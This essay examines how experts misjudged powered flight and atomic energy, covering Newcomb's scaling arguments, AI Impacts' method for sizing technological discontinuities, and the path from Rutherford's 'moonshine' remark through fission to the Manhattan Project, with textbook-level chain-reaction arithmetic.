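# When technology outruns expectations: how experts and institutions misjudged new technologies, and how often large jumps occur

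## Powered flight and the different ways to misjudge a technology

Technology forecasting is the attempt to judge in advance whether a new device or process will work, when it will arrive and what it will change. Scientists, governments and investors all have to do it, and they have made large mistakes in both directions. Distinguished people have called a machine impossible weeks before it worked, and others have promised machines that came late or never. This record has drawn new attention because of artificial intelligence (AI). People who disagree about how fast AI will advance, or how ready governments will be, often argue from earlier cases such as flight and the atomic bomb.

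Such arguments tend to mix three kinds of mistake that have little in common. A feasibility error is a wrong judgement about whether something can be done at all, a timing error is one about when someone will do it, and an importance error is one about how much it will matter afterwards. A person can avoid one and still make another, and different evidence would have corrected each.

People misjudged powered flight in all of these ways within a few years. On 17 December 1903 the brothers Wilbur and Orville Wright, from Dayton, Ohio, made the first controlled, powered flights in a heavier-than-air machine at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The best-known American attempt, by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had just failed in public. Langley had his machine catapulted over the Potomac River on 7 October and again on 8 December. Both times it crashed straight into the water,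 as Now I Know's *A Million Years, Give or Take* recounts, and the pilot, Charles Manly, came out unhurt. Several sceptical remarks that people still quote date from the weeks around those launches.

### Whether it could be done

Simon Newcomb, an astronomer and mathematician with a worldwide reputation, made the most careful case against flight. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, a magazine article of September 1901, he argued that flight depended on scientific discoveries that nobody had yet made. He expected the first successful flyer to be the work of a watchmaker and to carry nothing heavier than an insect, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Down to Earth* (2009) reprints. He returned to the subject in the *Independent*, a weekly, on 22 October 1903, two weeks after Langley's first failure. His reasoning appears most fully in a chapter that he assembled mainly from the 1903 article for *Side-lights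 on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (Newcomb, 1906).

Newcomb's main argument was a scaling law. If a designer doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight increases eightfold, because weight grows with the cube of length, but its wing surface increases only fourfold, because area grows with the square. Each square foot of wing must then carry twice the load, and every further doubling of size doubles the load again. Newcomb imagined a machine small enough for a watch-case that could fly round a room with a button. At double the size, it might carry two or three buttons, but never more than four. Beyond some size the machine could no longer hold itself up, and he doubted that a machine of any size would support a human being. This argument was already in the 1903 article, *The Prospects for Flying*, according to a newspaper summary.

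The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to machines of one design at different sizes. Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a builder could change the design, in effect by combining many small machines, and Newcomb conceded the point. Newcomb's own text also allowed another solution, because he accepted that an inclined plane driven fast enough could bear any required weight. Lift rises roughly with the square of speed, so a machine with twice the dimensions needs only about 1.4 times the speed to carry eight times the weight. The law makes large flying machines harder to build, but it does not set a limit anywhere near the weight of a man.

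Newcomb considered only steam and electric engines. Octave Chanute, an engineer who in the 1890s had surveyed earlier attempts at flight, had thought that steam engines were already light enough to make a start and that a gas or petroleum engine might be even better. The Wrights' petrol engine first ran in February 1903.

Newcomb also asked how a pilot could stop. He argued that speed alone holds an aeroplane up, so a pilot who slowed down would begin to fall and any engine failure would be fatal, whereas a steamship with a broken engine floats until help comes. The worry was sensible, but the Wrights had largely answered it by the time he published it. JF Ptak Science Books (2020), a bookseller's history blog, describes a German-language report of March 1903 on the brothers' 1902 glider. In it, Nimführ credited them with about 700 flights, the longest of 189 metres and 26 seconds, and stressed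 how promptly the glider responded to its rudder. A glider has no engine, so each of those flights was a descent without power. Nimführ thought that flying several kilometres, or into a headwind, would take an engine. Chanute described the Wrights' gliding to the Aéro-Club de France in April 1903, and the club's journal printed his speech that month.

Evidence against two of Newcomb's points was therefore in print, in German and French, six months before his article. He may well have been unaware of it. His chapter discusses Langley, Bell and the inventor Hiram Maxim but never mentions the Wrights, even in the 1906 book.

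Newcomb also argued more generally that people almost never solve a problem on which their predecessors have worked in vain, unless they first discover some agency those predecessors had no conception of. He was reasoning from a base rate, which is how often something happens in a whole class of cases, and using it as a starting estimate for a new case. That estimate was respectable, since every earlier attempt at powered flight had failed. But specific evidence should override a starting estimate, and a glider that carried a man under good control hundreds of times was such evidence. Doubt was reasonable in 1901. By late 1903, someone who had seen only Langley's machine could still reasonably doubt that powered flight would work, but could not reasonably be almost certain that it wouldn't.

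Newcomb's certainty varied from text to text. In the *Independent* he compared flight with squaring the circle, which mathematicians had proved impossible, but added that he did not claim this as a necessary conclusion. He thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would see natural forces used for flight between continents, according to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes*. In his 1906 book, *Side-lights on Astronomy*, he called this only "not impossible". The book also contains his most famous sentence, which says that the case against any practicable machine for long flights, using known substances, machinery and forces, was as complete as a physical demonstration can be. The sentence may be older than the book, since the preface says that the chapter also draws partly on the 1901 article, but Newcomb still included it more than two years after Kitty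 Hawk. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted it against him when an aviator flew such a distance in a machine that needed no new force of nature.

An even blunter statement, that heavier-than-air flight is insignificant "if not utterly impossible", is also attributed to him, but Today in Science History has found no original source for it. Collections of failed predictions suffer from a selection effect because their compilers choose striking cases and leave out hedged statements and sceptics who turned out to be right.

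### When it would be done

On 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's first crash, the New York Times (1903) published *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, an editorial that people now cite as the classic timing error. The writer did not call flight impossible. He accepted that the mathematics of Langley's team was probably faultless, and blamed the difference between the design and the machine as built. No builder makes a machine exactly as designed, and he thought even the smallest unavoidable deviation would be too large in a flying machine.

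The writer based his time estimate on an analogy with birds. He supposed that evolution might need a thousand years to fit a bird with rudimentary wings for easy flight, or ten thousand years for a bird with no wings. He concluded that mathematicians and mechanics working together might produce a flying machine in one million to ten million years, a thousand times the figures for birds. His only stated basis for that multiplier was that a bird strives to fly while a machine is passive matter. He was plainly enjoying himself, so the range should not be read as a considered forecast. But he still told the public that the effort was a waste, and the Wrights flew 69 days later.

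His evidence was one failed launch, and it is still unclear what that launch showed. An older history, *Samuel Pierpoint Langley*, says Langley's machine was fully capable of sustained flight and that only launching accidents prevented it. Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* says the machine could not fly until Glenn Curtiss redesigned it years later, and that even then it barely flew. On either account, the crash was very weak evidence about anyone else's machine. Nikola Tesla (1903) responded to the same news in *Mr. Tesla Praises Professor Langley*, protesting that Langley had had nothing to go by, "not even a theory". If so, an early failure was to be expected and was little evidence of how far off success was.

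After the second crash, the newspaper advised Langley to stop wasting his time and turn to more useful work. Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) dates that editorial to 10 December 1903, a week before the Wrights flew. The advice was defensible for a man whose machine had twice gone into the river, but it was badly wrong as a view of flying in general. The editorial writer had no means of telling whether the fault lay with Langley's machine or with the idea of flight, because the competing project was a small one run by two brothers in Ohio.

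### How much it would matter, and who prepared

A working machine shows that a technology is feasible, but not how important it will be. In March 1904 Chanute published a survey of aeronautics in The Popular Science Monthly (1904). He knew the Wrights well and had visited their camp in three successive years. JF Ptak Science Books (2009) finds it puzzling that he still seems to have avoided describing the Wrights' flight, acknowledging only "an initial success" before discussing how such a machine might be used.

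Four and a half years later, flights had become much longer, but some experts were still unimpressed. In *Tesla on Aeroplanes*, Tesla (1908) asked readers of the New York Times what was so very different between a man who flies for half an hour and another with a more powerful machine. He argued that the successful heavier-than-air flyer would be of another kind. He discounted the value of longer flights, but he did not misjudge whether flight was feasible, since he already had the Wrights' results.

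That kind of improvement can matter a great deal because of threshold effects, in which steady improvement yields nothing useful until it passes a critical value, and then yields a great deal at once. An aeroplane with a range of 1,500 miles cannot cross the Atlantic non-stop, but one with a range of somewhat over 1,600 miles can cross faster than any ship, as happened in 1919.

Newcomb had a better argument than either of them about how important flight would be, although he applied it to airships. He observed that much of the cost of sending goods from Chicago to London lies in loading and unloading trains and ships, so a vehicle that flew across the Atlantic would not necessarily compete with the steamer. This argument has held up well for bulk freight but not for passengers.

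Armies, ministries and legislators have to act on judgements like these, and they usually act late. The response lag is the time from the first working demonstration of a technology to the first institution or rule able to deal with it. Wilbur Wright trained pilots for the US Army in 1909, so if an army with its own pilots counts as such an institution, the American lag was nearly six years. The lag is measured from the first demonstration regardless of who saw it, so part of it may be time in which the people responsible had no good reason to believe the reports. This may apply to the Wrights, whom newspapermen of the time described as reticent.

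### A surprise without a jump

A surprise is an outcome that differs from what informed people forecast. Flight in 1903 surprised Newcomb and the New York Times, but a claim that the technology itself leapt forward needs separate evidence.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology to inform forecasts about AI, calls such a leap a discontinuity. It defines this as a sudden advance on some measure, sized by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the group classes a jump worth 10 to 100 years as moderate and one worth at least 100 years as large. A discontinuity is robust if the new point lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. The group found only ten events that produced a large, robust discontinuity.

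The Wrights' first powered aeroplane was not a large jump in speed or distance. In airspeed records from 1903 to 1976, AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years' progress, a 19-year jump by the British Fairey Delta 2 jet in 1956. The first aeroplane was not fast compared with other transport either. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts its top speed at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. The aeroplane was therefore at most six years ahead of ships, and probably not ahead at all if top speeds are compared, since the liner kept up its average for thousands of miles. The first powered aeroplanes flew hundreds of feet, but the Wrights' best glide in 1902 had already covered about 620 feet.

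AI Impacts needs at least two earlier data points to measure a jump, and airspeed records begin with the Wrights, so no method of this kind could measure the first flight itself. In December 1903, a machine kept itself and a man in the air under its own power, a yes-or-no change with no earlier trend to compare it with. But the quantities that made it possible, such as engine weight and glider control, had been improving for years, and anyone who followed them could see that.

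A discontinuity can also happen without surprise, because an engineer who watches a trend approach a known threshold can see the large jump coming.

### How to size a jump

The size of a discontinuity is the number of years that progress at the old rate would have needed to reach the new point, minus the years that actually passed. The old rate is the average rate of progress up to the last point before the jump. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. A measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. It now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

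The phrase "the old rate" causes the difficulty, and explosives show how much can depend on it. Explosives are usually compared by their relative effectiveness factor, the mass of TNT needed to match one unit of the explosive. According to Grace, explosives went from about 0.5 to about 2 on this scale in roughly a thousand years, and a nuclear bomb of 1945 then reached about 4,500.

Suppose first that progress was exponential, multiplying by a constant factor in each period. Going from 0.5 to 2 takes two doublings, so each doubling took 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 multiplies it by 2,250, or about 11.1 doublings. At 500 years each, the bomb equaled about 5,600 years of progress.

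Now suppose progress was linear. The gain of 1.5 in a thousand years is 0.0015 a year. At that rate, the bomb's gain of 4,498 would have taken about 3 million years.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives a figure of about 7,000 years, assuming an exponential trend. This differs from 5,600 only because the inputs are less rounded, with gunpowder at 0.5 in the year 800 and the best chemical explosive at 1.85 in 1942. The page also says that a linear trend, or an exponential one without the gunpowder point, still gives more than 3,000 years. That is true but doesn't show how widely the results vary, since a straight line through the same unrounded inputs gives about 3.8 million years.

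| Inputs | Exponential trend | Linear trend |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded: 0.5 to 2 in 1,000 years | about 5,600 years | about 3 million years |
| Unrounded: 0.5 in 800, 1.85 in 1942 | about 6,800 years | about 3.8 million years |

The earlier data can't show which curve is right. With the rounded figures, the two assumptions give values of 1.0 and 1.25 at the halfway point, and the records are too sparse to distinguish between them. Extended to 4,500, their values differ by a factor of more than 500. AI Impacts leaves the choice to its researchers' judgement and asks them to favour the exponential in ambiguous cases. This is the cautious choice for a curve that bends upward, because it makes the jump smaller.

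The size of a jump depends as much on the measure as on the curve. The atomic bomb was not a clear advance in cost. AI Impacts estimates that a ton of TNT cost about $10,400 in 1920, and that the same energy from one more bomb of the 1945 type cost about $16,800, both in 2014 dollars. Spreading the cost of the whole programme over the first nine bombs raises the second figure to about $111,000. These estimates are rough, and the TNT price covers only the explosive, while the bomb price covers the whole weapon. They still show that a technology can jump ahead by thousands of years of progress on one measure without any jump on another that a buyer might care about more.

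A commenter in *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects to the whole exercise, arguing that nobody would have thought of drawing this particular line before the bomb existed. The objection is largely fair about how researchers find such cases, since AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It is weaker against the bomb's classification, because the bomb exceeds the 100-year mark by a factor of more than thirty on every curve AI Impacts tried. But it is a reason not to quote "7,000 years" as a measurement, and it matters more for smaller jumps, where a different curve can remove the discontinuity altogether.

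## Atomic energy from "moonshine" to the bomb, 1933–1945

Physics gave people a reason to expect the atomic bomb, though the long record of chemical explosives did not. From about 1903 physicists knew that atoms hold enormous stores of energy, because radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings. For the next thirty-five years they disagreed about whether anyone could release that energy at will. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects forecasts from this period. Vladimir Vernadsky, a Russian mineralogist, wrote in 1922 that people would inevitably release the energy, though perhaps not for a century. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane also expected this, but only after someone had travelled to the moon. Robert Millikan, who led the California Institute of Technology, believed that the creator had put some foolproof elements into nature and that people could do no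 great damage with atoms.

### Rutherford in September 1933

Ernest Rutherford had discovered the atomic nucleus and directed the Cavendish Laboratory at Cambridge, so his opinion carried great weight. In 1932 two of his colleagues, John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton, had split lithium nuclei with protons accelerated in a machine, and some newspapers had promised an age of boundless energy. Rutherford responded to these hopes on 11 September 1933, in a speech to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. Reporters recorded his words in several versions.

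Badash and colleagues quote the New York Times version of Rutherford's remark, that anyone who thinks we can use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" is talking moonshine. The London Times report, reprinted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), has no such phrase about the present. It begins by calling "these processes", meaning the proton experiments, a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy, but ends with the broader remark that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Today in Science History also credits The Times, but with different wording, so at least one of the two versions is inexact. Nature's report four days later had only "the merest moonshine". According to a cable printed in New Zealand as the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), experiments had proved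 the hopes of atomic power to be moonshine.

If Rutherford included the qualifier, he was judging the equipment of 1933. People usually remember the shorter version, which would be a feasibility error. The qualified version fits better with his 1904 textbook, where he wrote that a small quantity of matter would yield an enormous amount of energy if anyone found a way to control how fast radioactive atoms disintegrate.

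He was right about protons. Physicists measure the energy of single particles in electronvolts, and a million electronvolts make 1 MeV. When a 1 MeV proton splits a lithium nucleus, the reaction releases about 17 MeV. But only about one proton in a hundred million succeeds, according to Badash and colleagues, so an experimenter uses 100 million MeV to release 17, or about one part in six million. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts direct hits at roughly one in a million, which still means using nearly 60,000 times as much energy as the reaction releases. To break even, one proton in 17 would have to succeed. The nucleus is a tiny target and its positive charge repels the proton, so nobody in 1933 knew how to improve the odds that much.

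Albert Einstein agreed, and compared the method to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds. Ernest Lawrence, who built accelerators at Berkeley, disagreed. He called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship" and said he would keep trying.

Rutherford did see what might make atomic energy practical. In 1932 James Chadwick, also at the Cavendish, had identified the neutron, which nuclei do not repel because it has no electric charge. In a lecture in January 1936, Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if only someone could produce them in quantity using little energy. The Soviet theorist Lev Landau had been more specific in 1934. If somebody found a reaction that was started by a neutron and released more neutrons, he said, "one is all set". Neither man gave a date or a probability, but each identified what was still needed, which was more useful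 than most of the confident forecasts on either side.

The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford took the possibility of atomic energy much more seriously than he let on. In a paper quoted by Backreaction, Jenkin suggests that Rutherford's later negative statements were a deliberate policy, meant to disguise and postpone a weapon he dreaded. Some evidence fits this view. At a Royal Society social event in about 1930, Rutherford told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on nuclear transformations might someday matter to the nation's defence. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* says he feared that people might release the energy before they had learned to live in peace. He had publicly expressed hope for such a delay in 1916.

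But if Rutherford had a policy of concealment, he would hardly have pointed a public audience towards slow neutrons in 1936. He had also been dismissive in private. In 1922, ten years before Chadwick discovered the neutron, he told an old friend not to be alarmed about atomic disintegration, because the Earth was so old that if it were feasible it should have happened long ago. (In a sense it had. In 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained a slow chain reaction about two billion years ago.) On this evidence Rutherford hedged more than his reputation suggests, but Jenkin's stronger claim that he had a deliberate policy remains conjecture.

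### Szilard's chain reaction and his patents

Rutherford's speech annoyed Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin that year and was living in London. Szilard went to the Cavendish and proposed a chain reaction, in which each event sets off the next. Alpha particles, which are helium nuclei, would knock protons out of light elements, and the protons would split lithium into more alpha particles. Rutherford knew how rarely either step works. He complained about the idea to the first person he met in the corridor, a visiting American named Kenneth Bainbridge. Szilard told a friend that Rutherford had thrown him out of his office.

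Szilard then had a much better idea, although historians dispute exactly when. He imagined an element whose nucleus absorbs one neutron and gives off two. In a large enough mass of it, one neutron would lead to two, then four, then eight, and the reaction would sustain itself. He applied for a patent in 1934, completed the specification in April 1935 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The public could not read it until 1949.

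The historian Alex Wellerstein concludes that this document described neither a bomb nor a workable reactor, though popular histories sometimes treat it as a patent on the atomic bomb. Szilard's main example alternates two reactions. A carbon nucleus absorbs a dineutron, a supposed bound pair of neutrons that nobody had observed, and gives off a single neutron. A beryllium nucleus then absorbs the single neutron and gives off a dineutron. Each step produces only one particle that can continue the chain, so the chain never grows. Wellerstein puts the energy from the pair of reactions at about 3.3 MeV, roughly a sixtieth of what splitting a uranium nucleus releases.

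Szilard also considered a reaction that would grow, in which beryllium absorbs one neutron and gives off two. Calculated with modern values for the masses, this reaction consumes 1.67 MeV instead of releasing energy. He knew of no element that did what he needed, and he designed the rest of the plant without one. Wellerstein therefore thinks it would have been reasonable for a physicist to dismiss the patent in 1934 or 1935.

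A reader who had once tried to trace the patent's official file objected that this was too harsh. Rutherford had suggested in 1920 that dineutrons might exist. The best published masses for helium and beryllium made the beryllium reaction look like a source of energy, but that was the mistake of the people who had measured them. Szilard named uranium as one of three promising elements and wrote that he could produce an explosion above a critical thickness. The reader added that Szilard's colleagues had never seen the patent and rejected atomic energy on general grounds. Wellerstein replied that it is easy to pick out the correct parts of a confused document once one knows the answer. Szilard suspected uranium because it gives off alpha particles, but this does not show that an element can sustain a chain reaction.

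The reply about the masses is a good defence of Szilard's competence, but the patent still lacked evidence that any element behaved in the right way. Szilard wanted to test the elements to find one that did, and British physicists' lack of enthusiasm for this is harder to excuse. Meanwhile, a group in Rome under Enrico Fermi was already firing neutrons at one element after another to create new radioactive substances. In 1934 the group split uranium nuclei without knowing it and mistook the products for elements heavier than uranium.

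By the end of 1938 Szilard had almost given up. On 21 December he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he had ruled out a chain reaction in indium, another element he had thought promising. Five weeks later he cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

### The discovery of fission and the reaction to it in 1939

That same December, two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, were trying to identify a substance that appeared when they bombarded uranium with neutrons. They expected radium, but the substance behaved chemically like barium, whose nucleus has little more than half the mass of uranium's. They said that identifying it as barium would be a drastic step that went against all previous experience in nuclear physics, and that a series of coincidences might have misled them.

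Hahn wrote to Lise Meitner, his former colleague, who had escaped to Sweden. Over Christmas, she and her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch, worked out an explanation by picturing the nucleus as a drop of liquid. A neutron adds enough energy to stretch the drop, the positive charges at its two ends push each other apart, and the drop breaks at the neck between them. They calculated that each break releases about 200 million electronvolts, compared with several million for ordinary radioactive decay and a few electronvolts for the most energetic chemical reactions. Frisch borrowed the word "fission" from biology.

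When he told Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the nucleus, on 3 January 1939, Bohr struck his forehead and exclaimed what fools they had all been. Three years earlier, he had said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal of using their energy seemed. Bohr took the news to the United States, where he and Fermi announced it at a conference in Washington on 26 January.

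Physicists at Berkeley learned of fission when Luis Alvarez read about it in a newspaper. He told the theorist Robert Oppenheimer, who offered what he thought was a proof that it was impossible. A few hours later Alvarez showed him the large electrical pulses that the fission fragments produced. Within minutes Oppenheimer suggested that fission should also release neutrons, and he was soon talking about power plants and bombs.

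Oppenheimer corrected his error about the feasibility of fission in an afternoon, whereas Simon Newcomb maintained his case against flight for years. Temperament may partly explain the difference, but evidence of fission was also much easier to get. The Wrights had worked on a remote beach, while a laboratory with a neutron source and some uranium could check fission in days. Teams in New York, Washington, Baltimore, Berkeley and Paris had done so by early February.

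A bomb was still far from certain, because nobody yet knew whether fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Frisch had not thought of a chain reaction until a colleague suggested one. He then concluded that it could not work, because if it could, uranium deposits would no longer exist in the ground. Rutherford had used much the same argument in 1922. The argument did not account for the fact that someone might purify uranium or arrange it in ways not found in ore deposits.

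In New York in early February, Szilard asked Fermi, who had left Italy and was now at Columbia University, to keep their results secret so that German physicists could not use them. Fermi answered "Nuts!" In Szilard's later account, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant, and Fermi said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction. When Rabi asked how remote, Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if one may die of it.

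Ten percent was a defensible estimate before anyone had counted the neutrons, and Szilard's objection did not depend on a higher one. Fermi thought a ten percent chance was too small to justify breaking with the tradition of open science, while Szilard thought the possible harm was large enough to justify acting at once. George Pegram, a dean at Columbia, also thought a bomb unlikely, but in March he arranged for Fermi to brief the US Navy because he thought someone had to explore the possibility of an explosive a million times as powerful as any known.

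By April, experiments in Paris and New York had produced estimates of between 2 and 3.5 neutrons per fission. The correct figure is about 2.5. Fermi dropped his opposition to secrecy once he saw evidence that fission released neutrons, but the Paris group published anyway, and the attempt at self-censorship collapsed.

Anyone who followed the news in 1939 could learn that a uranium bomb was conceivable. A Washington Evening Star reporter attended the January conference and reported on the front page that the finding had no present significance as a practical power source. On 11 February the magazine Science News Letter made what seems to be the first link in print between fission and explosives, though it told readers to discount talk of the world blowing up. By 5 May William Laurence was writing in the New York Times that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole in the earth 100 miles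 across, a wild exaggeration. In June Siegfried Flügge, a physicist in Berlin, published a calculation that all the uranium in a large enough mass would react in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

Bohr thought a bomb was physically possible but far too hard to manufacture. He had realised in February that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. In April he told colleagues at Princeton that it was preposterous to expect anyone to separate enough of it, because making a bomb would "take the entire efforts of a country". Later that month he told a meeting of the American Physical Society that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could destroy everything for miles around. He was nearly right about the effort required, but he wrongly assumed that no country would make it.

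Many of his colleagues also thought a bomb was far off. Badash and colleagues conclude that nuclear physicists expected the next generation to build the weapon, if anyone did. The evidence for these expectations is weaker than the evidence for the events themselves, because it comes partly from questionnaires and interviews conducted decades later. The historians wrote to 70 scientists in the 1980s, and 37 replied. Scientists who recalled having doubts in 1939 knew by then that the bomb had been built, and some had helped build it. But Bohr's remark at Princeton and the small sums that physicists sought in 1939 also suggest that few expected a weapon soon.

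Badash and colleagues convincingly explain why fission came as such a surprise after decades of talk about atomic energy. Optimists and pessimists both based their forecasts on the known reactions, in which a nucleus never lost anything larger than an alpha particle, and asked whether anyone could make those reactions more efficient. Lawrence thought better aim would make them more efficient, and Rutherford disagreed. Neither considered that a nucleus might break in two, even though tables of atomic masses already showed that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy.

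Almost nobody anticipated nuclear fission. Badash and colleagues write that nobody did, but in 1934 the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that uranium might break into several large pieces when neutrons hit it. She offered no mechanism, and other researchers ignored her.

Rutherford's calculations about protons remained correct after 1939, but they no longer mattered to whether a bomb was possible. An estimate of how far a known method can go sets no limit on what a different method might do, and nobody in 1933 could have given a well-founded date for a discovery that no theory predicted. But someone could have identified which discovery would matter and then watched for it, as Landau did.

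### How Frisch and Peierls changed the estimate

When Britain went to war in September 1939, its leading scientific advisers did not expect an atomic bomb. Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, thought nobody could make one. Frederick Lindemann of Oxford usually disagreed with Tizard, but in August he had persuaded Winston Churchill to give the air ministry the same advice.

They had good reasons if the material was ordinary uranium. More than 99 percent of it is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. A chain reaction in natural uranium therefore dies out unless another material, such as graphite, slows the neutrons to speeds at which they easily split the rare uranium-235. A reactor can work this way, but a bomb cannot, because slow neutrons take so long to get from one nucleus to the next that the uranium heats up, expands and stops reacting before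 it has released much energy.

Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at Birmingham, had already worked out how to calculate a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. In June 1939 he hesitated to publish the work, but went ahead because he thought a bomb would need more separated uranium-235 than anyone was likely to produce. In the spring of 1940 he and Frisch, who had also come to Birmingham, asked how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need.

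In pure uranium-235, fast neutrons can sustain the chain reaction without being slowed down. The lump only has to be big enough to keep most of its neutrons from escaping. Neutrons are released throughout the lump's volume and escape through its surface. Volume grows faster than surface area, so a larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons. Newcomb had used the same square-cube law to argue that large aircraft could not fly. For a bomb, it means that the chain reaction grows once the lump is above a certain size.

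Frisch and Peierls calculated that the critical mass was a matter of kilograms, where earlier estimates had run to tons. Their figure was too low, because they had to guess how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235. Textbooks now put the critical mass of a bare sphere at about 50 kilograms. But a country at war might still hope to separate that much, and an aircraft could carry it. Frisch and Peierls also proposed a way to bring the parts of the bomb together so that the chain reaction would not start too early.

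Later textbook values show why so small a mass is enough. Suppose that, of the 2.5 neutrons each fission releases, two on average go on to split another nucleus. One fission leads to two, those two to four, and so on. After 80 such generations, counting the first fission as generation one, the total number of fissions is

2⁸⁰ − 1 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴.

Since 235 grams of uranium-235 contain 6.0 × 10²³ nuclei, 1.2 × 10²⁴ nuclei weigh about 470 grams. Each fission releases 200 MeV, or 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, so fissioning all the nuclei releases about 3.9 × 10¹³ joules. A kiloton of TNT releases 4.2 × 10¹² joules, so half a kilogram of uranium gives an explosion of about 9 kilotons. A fast neutron takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second to reach its next nucleus, and the whole chain reaction takes less than a millionth of a second.

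| Generations | Fissions so far | Uranium split | Energy released, as TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | less than a billionth of a gram | 0.008 grams |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.45 milligrams | 9 kilograms |
| 70 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.46 grams | 9 tons |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.47 kilograms | 9,000 tons |

The last ten generations release 99.9 percent of the energy. If the uranium flies apart ten generations too soon, it explodes with the force of 9 tons of TNT instead of 9,000. This is why neutron speed matters so much.

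A nuclear chain reaction has an extreme threshold. If each fission causes on average 0.95 further fissions, a chain that begins with one neutron ends after about 20 fissions (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + ... = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20), too few for anyone nearby to notice. If the average is above one, the chain can grow until the material blows itself apart. A laboratory could therefore improve its uranium for years without any dramatic result, and only someone who had done the calculation would know how close it was to the threshold.

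### From Einstein's letter to the Trinity test

American officials heard about fission within weeks of its discovery. After Fermi's briefing in March 1939, the navy offered the Carnegie Institution of Washington $1,500 for research. The institution declined the money for reasons of internal policy but agreed to do the work. The navy was most interested in an engine that used no oxygen and could keep a submarine under water indefinitely.

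Szilard spent that summer looking for private money and worrying about Germany. He learned that Belgium controlled a rich supply of uranium ore in the Congo, and went to see Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen. Their plan became a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, which Szilard drafted and Einstein signed. Even the people who took the threat most seriously were guessing about the weapon's form. They warned that a single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port and some of the surrounding territory, but thought it might be too heavy for an aircraft.

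They suggested only that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep government departments informed, help with the supply of ore and look for private donors. They did not ask him to pay for the research. Badash and colleagues point out that American universities had almost no tradition of taking government money, and that neither the army nor the navy was spending more than $7 million a year on research.

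Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, offered to deliver the letter but waited for a good moment, and Germany invaded Poland in the meantime. He saw Roosevelt on 11 October, 70 days after the date on the letter, and Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. At its first meeting, on 21 October, the army's representative argued that wars were won by troop morale, not new weapons. The physicist Eugene Wigner suggested that in that case the army could do with a smaller weapons budget, and the officer irritably told the physicists they would get their money. They received $6,000 early in 1940.

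Germany had moved faster. By the summer of 1939 its army had an office for nuclear research, and according to a historian quoted by Badash and colleagues, no other world power had a military office working only on fission when the war began. The early office was not enough, and Germany never built a bomb.

The memorandum by Frisch and Peierls led the British government to form a group of scientists code-named MAUD. Its members divided the work among several universities and in 1941 reported that a bomb was feasible. Britain sent the report to Washington and then, in August, authorised its own programme. Mark Oliphant, who headed the physics department where Frisch and Peierls had worked, travelled to the United States that summer and was shocked to find that Briggs had left the report unread in his safe. After failing to interest Briggs in it, Oliphant took his case to Vannevar Bush and James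 Conant, who were running American war research.

After that, Roosevelt approved a much larger American programme in October 1941, and the army took it over as the Manhattan Project in 1942, more than three years after Bohr and Fermi's announcement. Einstein's letter is more famous than the British report, but it had produced only a committee and a few thousand dollars. Badash and colleagues think that other events would probably have led to a bomb project without the letter, and that the committee's handling might have left it a minor episode if nobody had pressed for action. Unlike Einstein's letter, the British report gave officials an estimate for a weapon small enough to make during the war.

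Bainbridge recalled that some of the scientists who joined the project did not believe anyone could build an atomic bomb, but had to prove it impossible themselves, because if they were wrong Hitler might get one first. On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago started, controlled and shut down the first chain reaction, in a pile of graphite and natural uranium. This removed one large doubt, whether a chain reaction could be sustained, but a reactor that runs on slow neutrons is still very different from a bomb.

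The project pursued two materials at once. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the task that Bohr had thought preposterous. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, turned uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists could separate by more familiar methods. Nobody had identified plutonium when Einstein signed the letter. The project cost about $2 billion, more than 300,000 times the first grant. Badash and colleagues suspect that history might have been different if anyone could have predicted that figure at the start.

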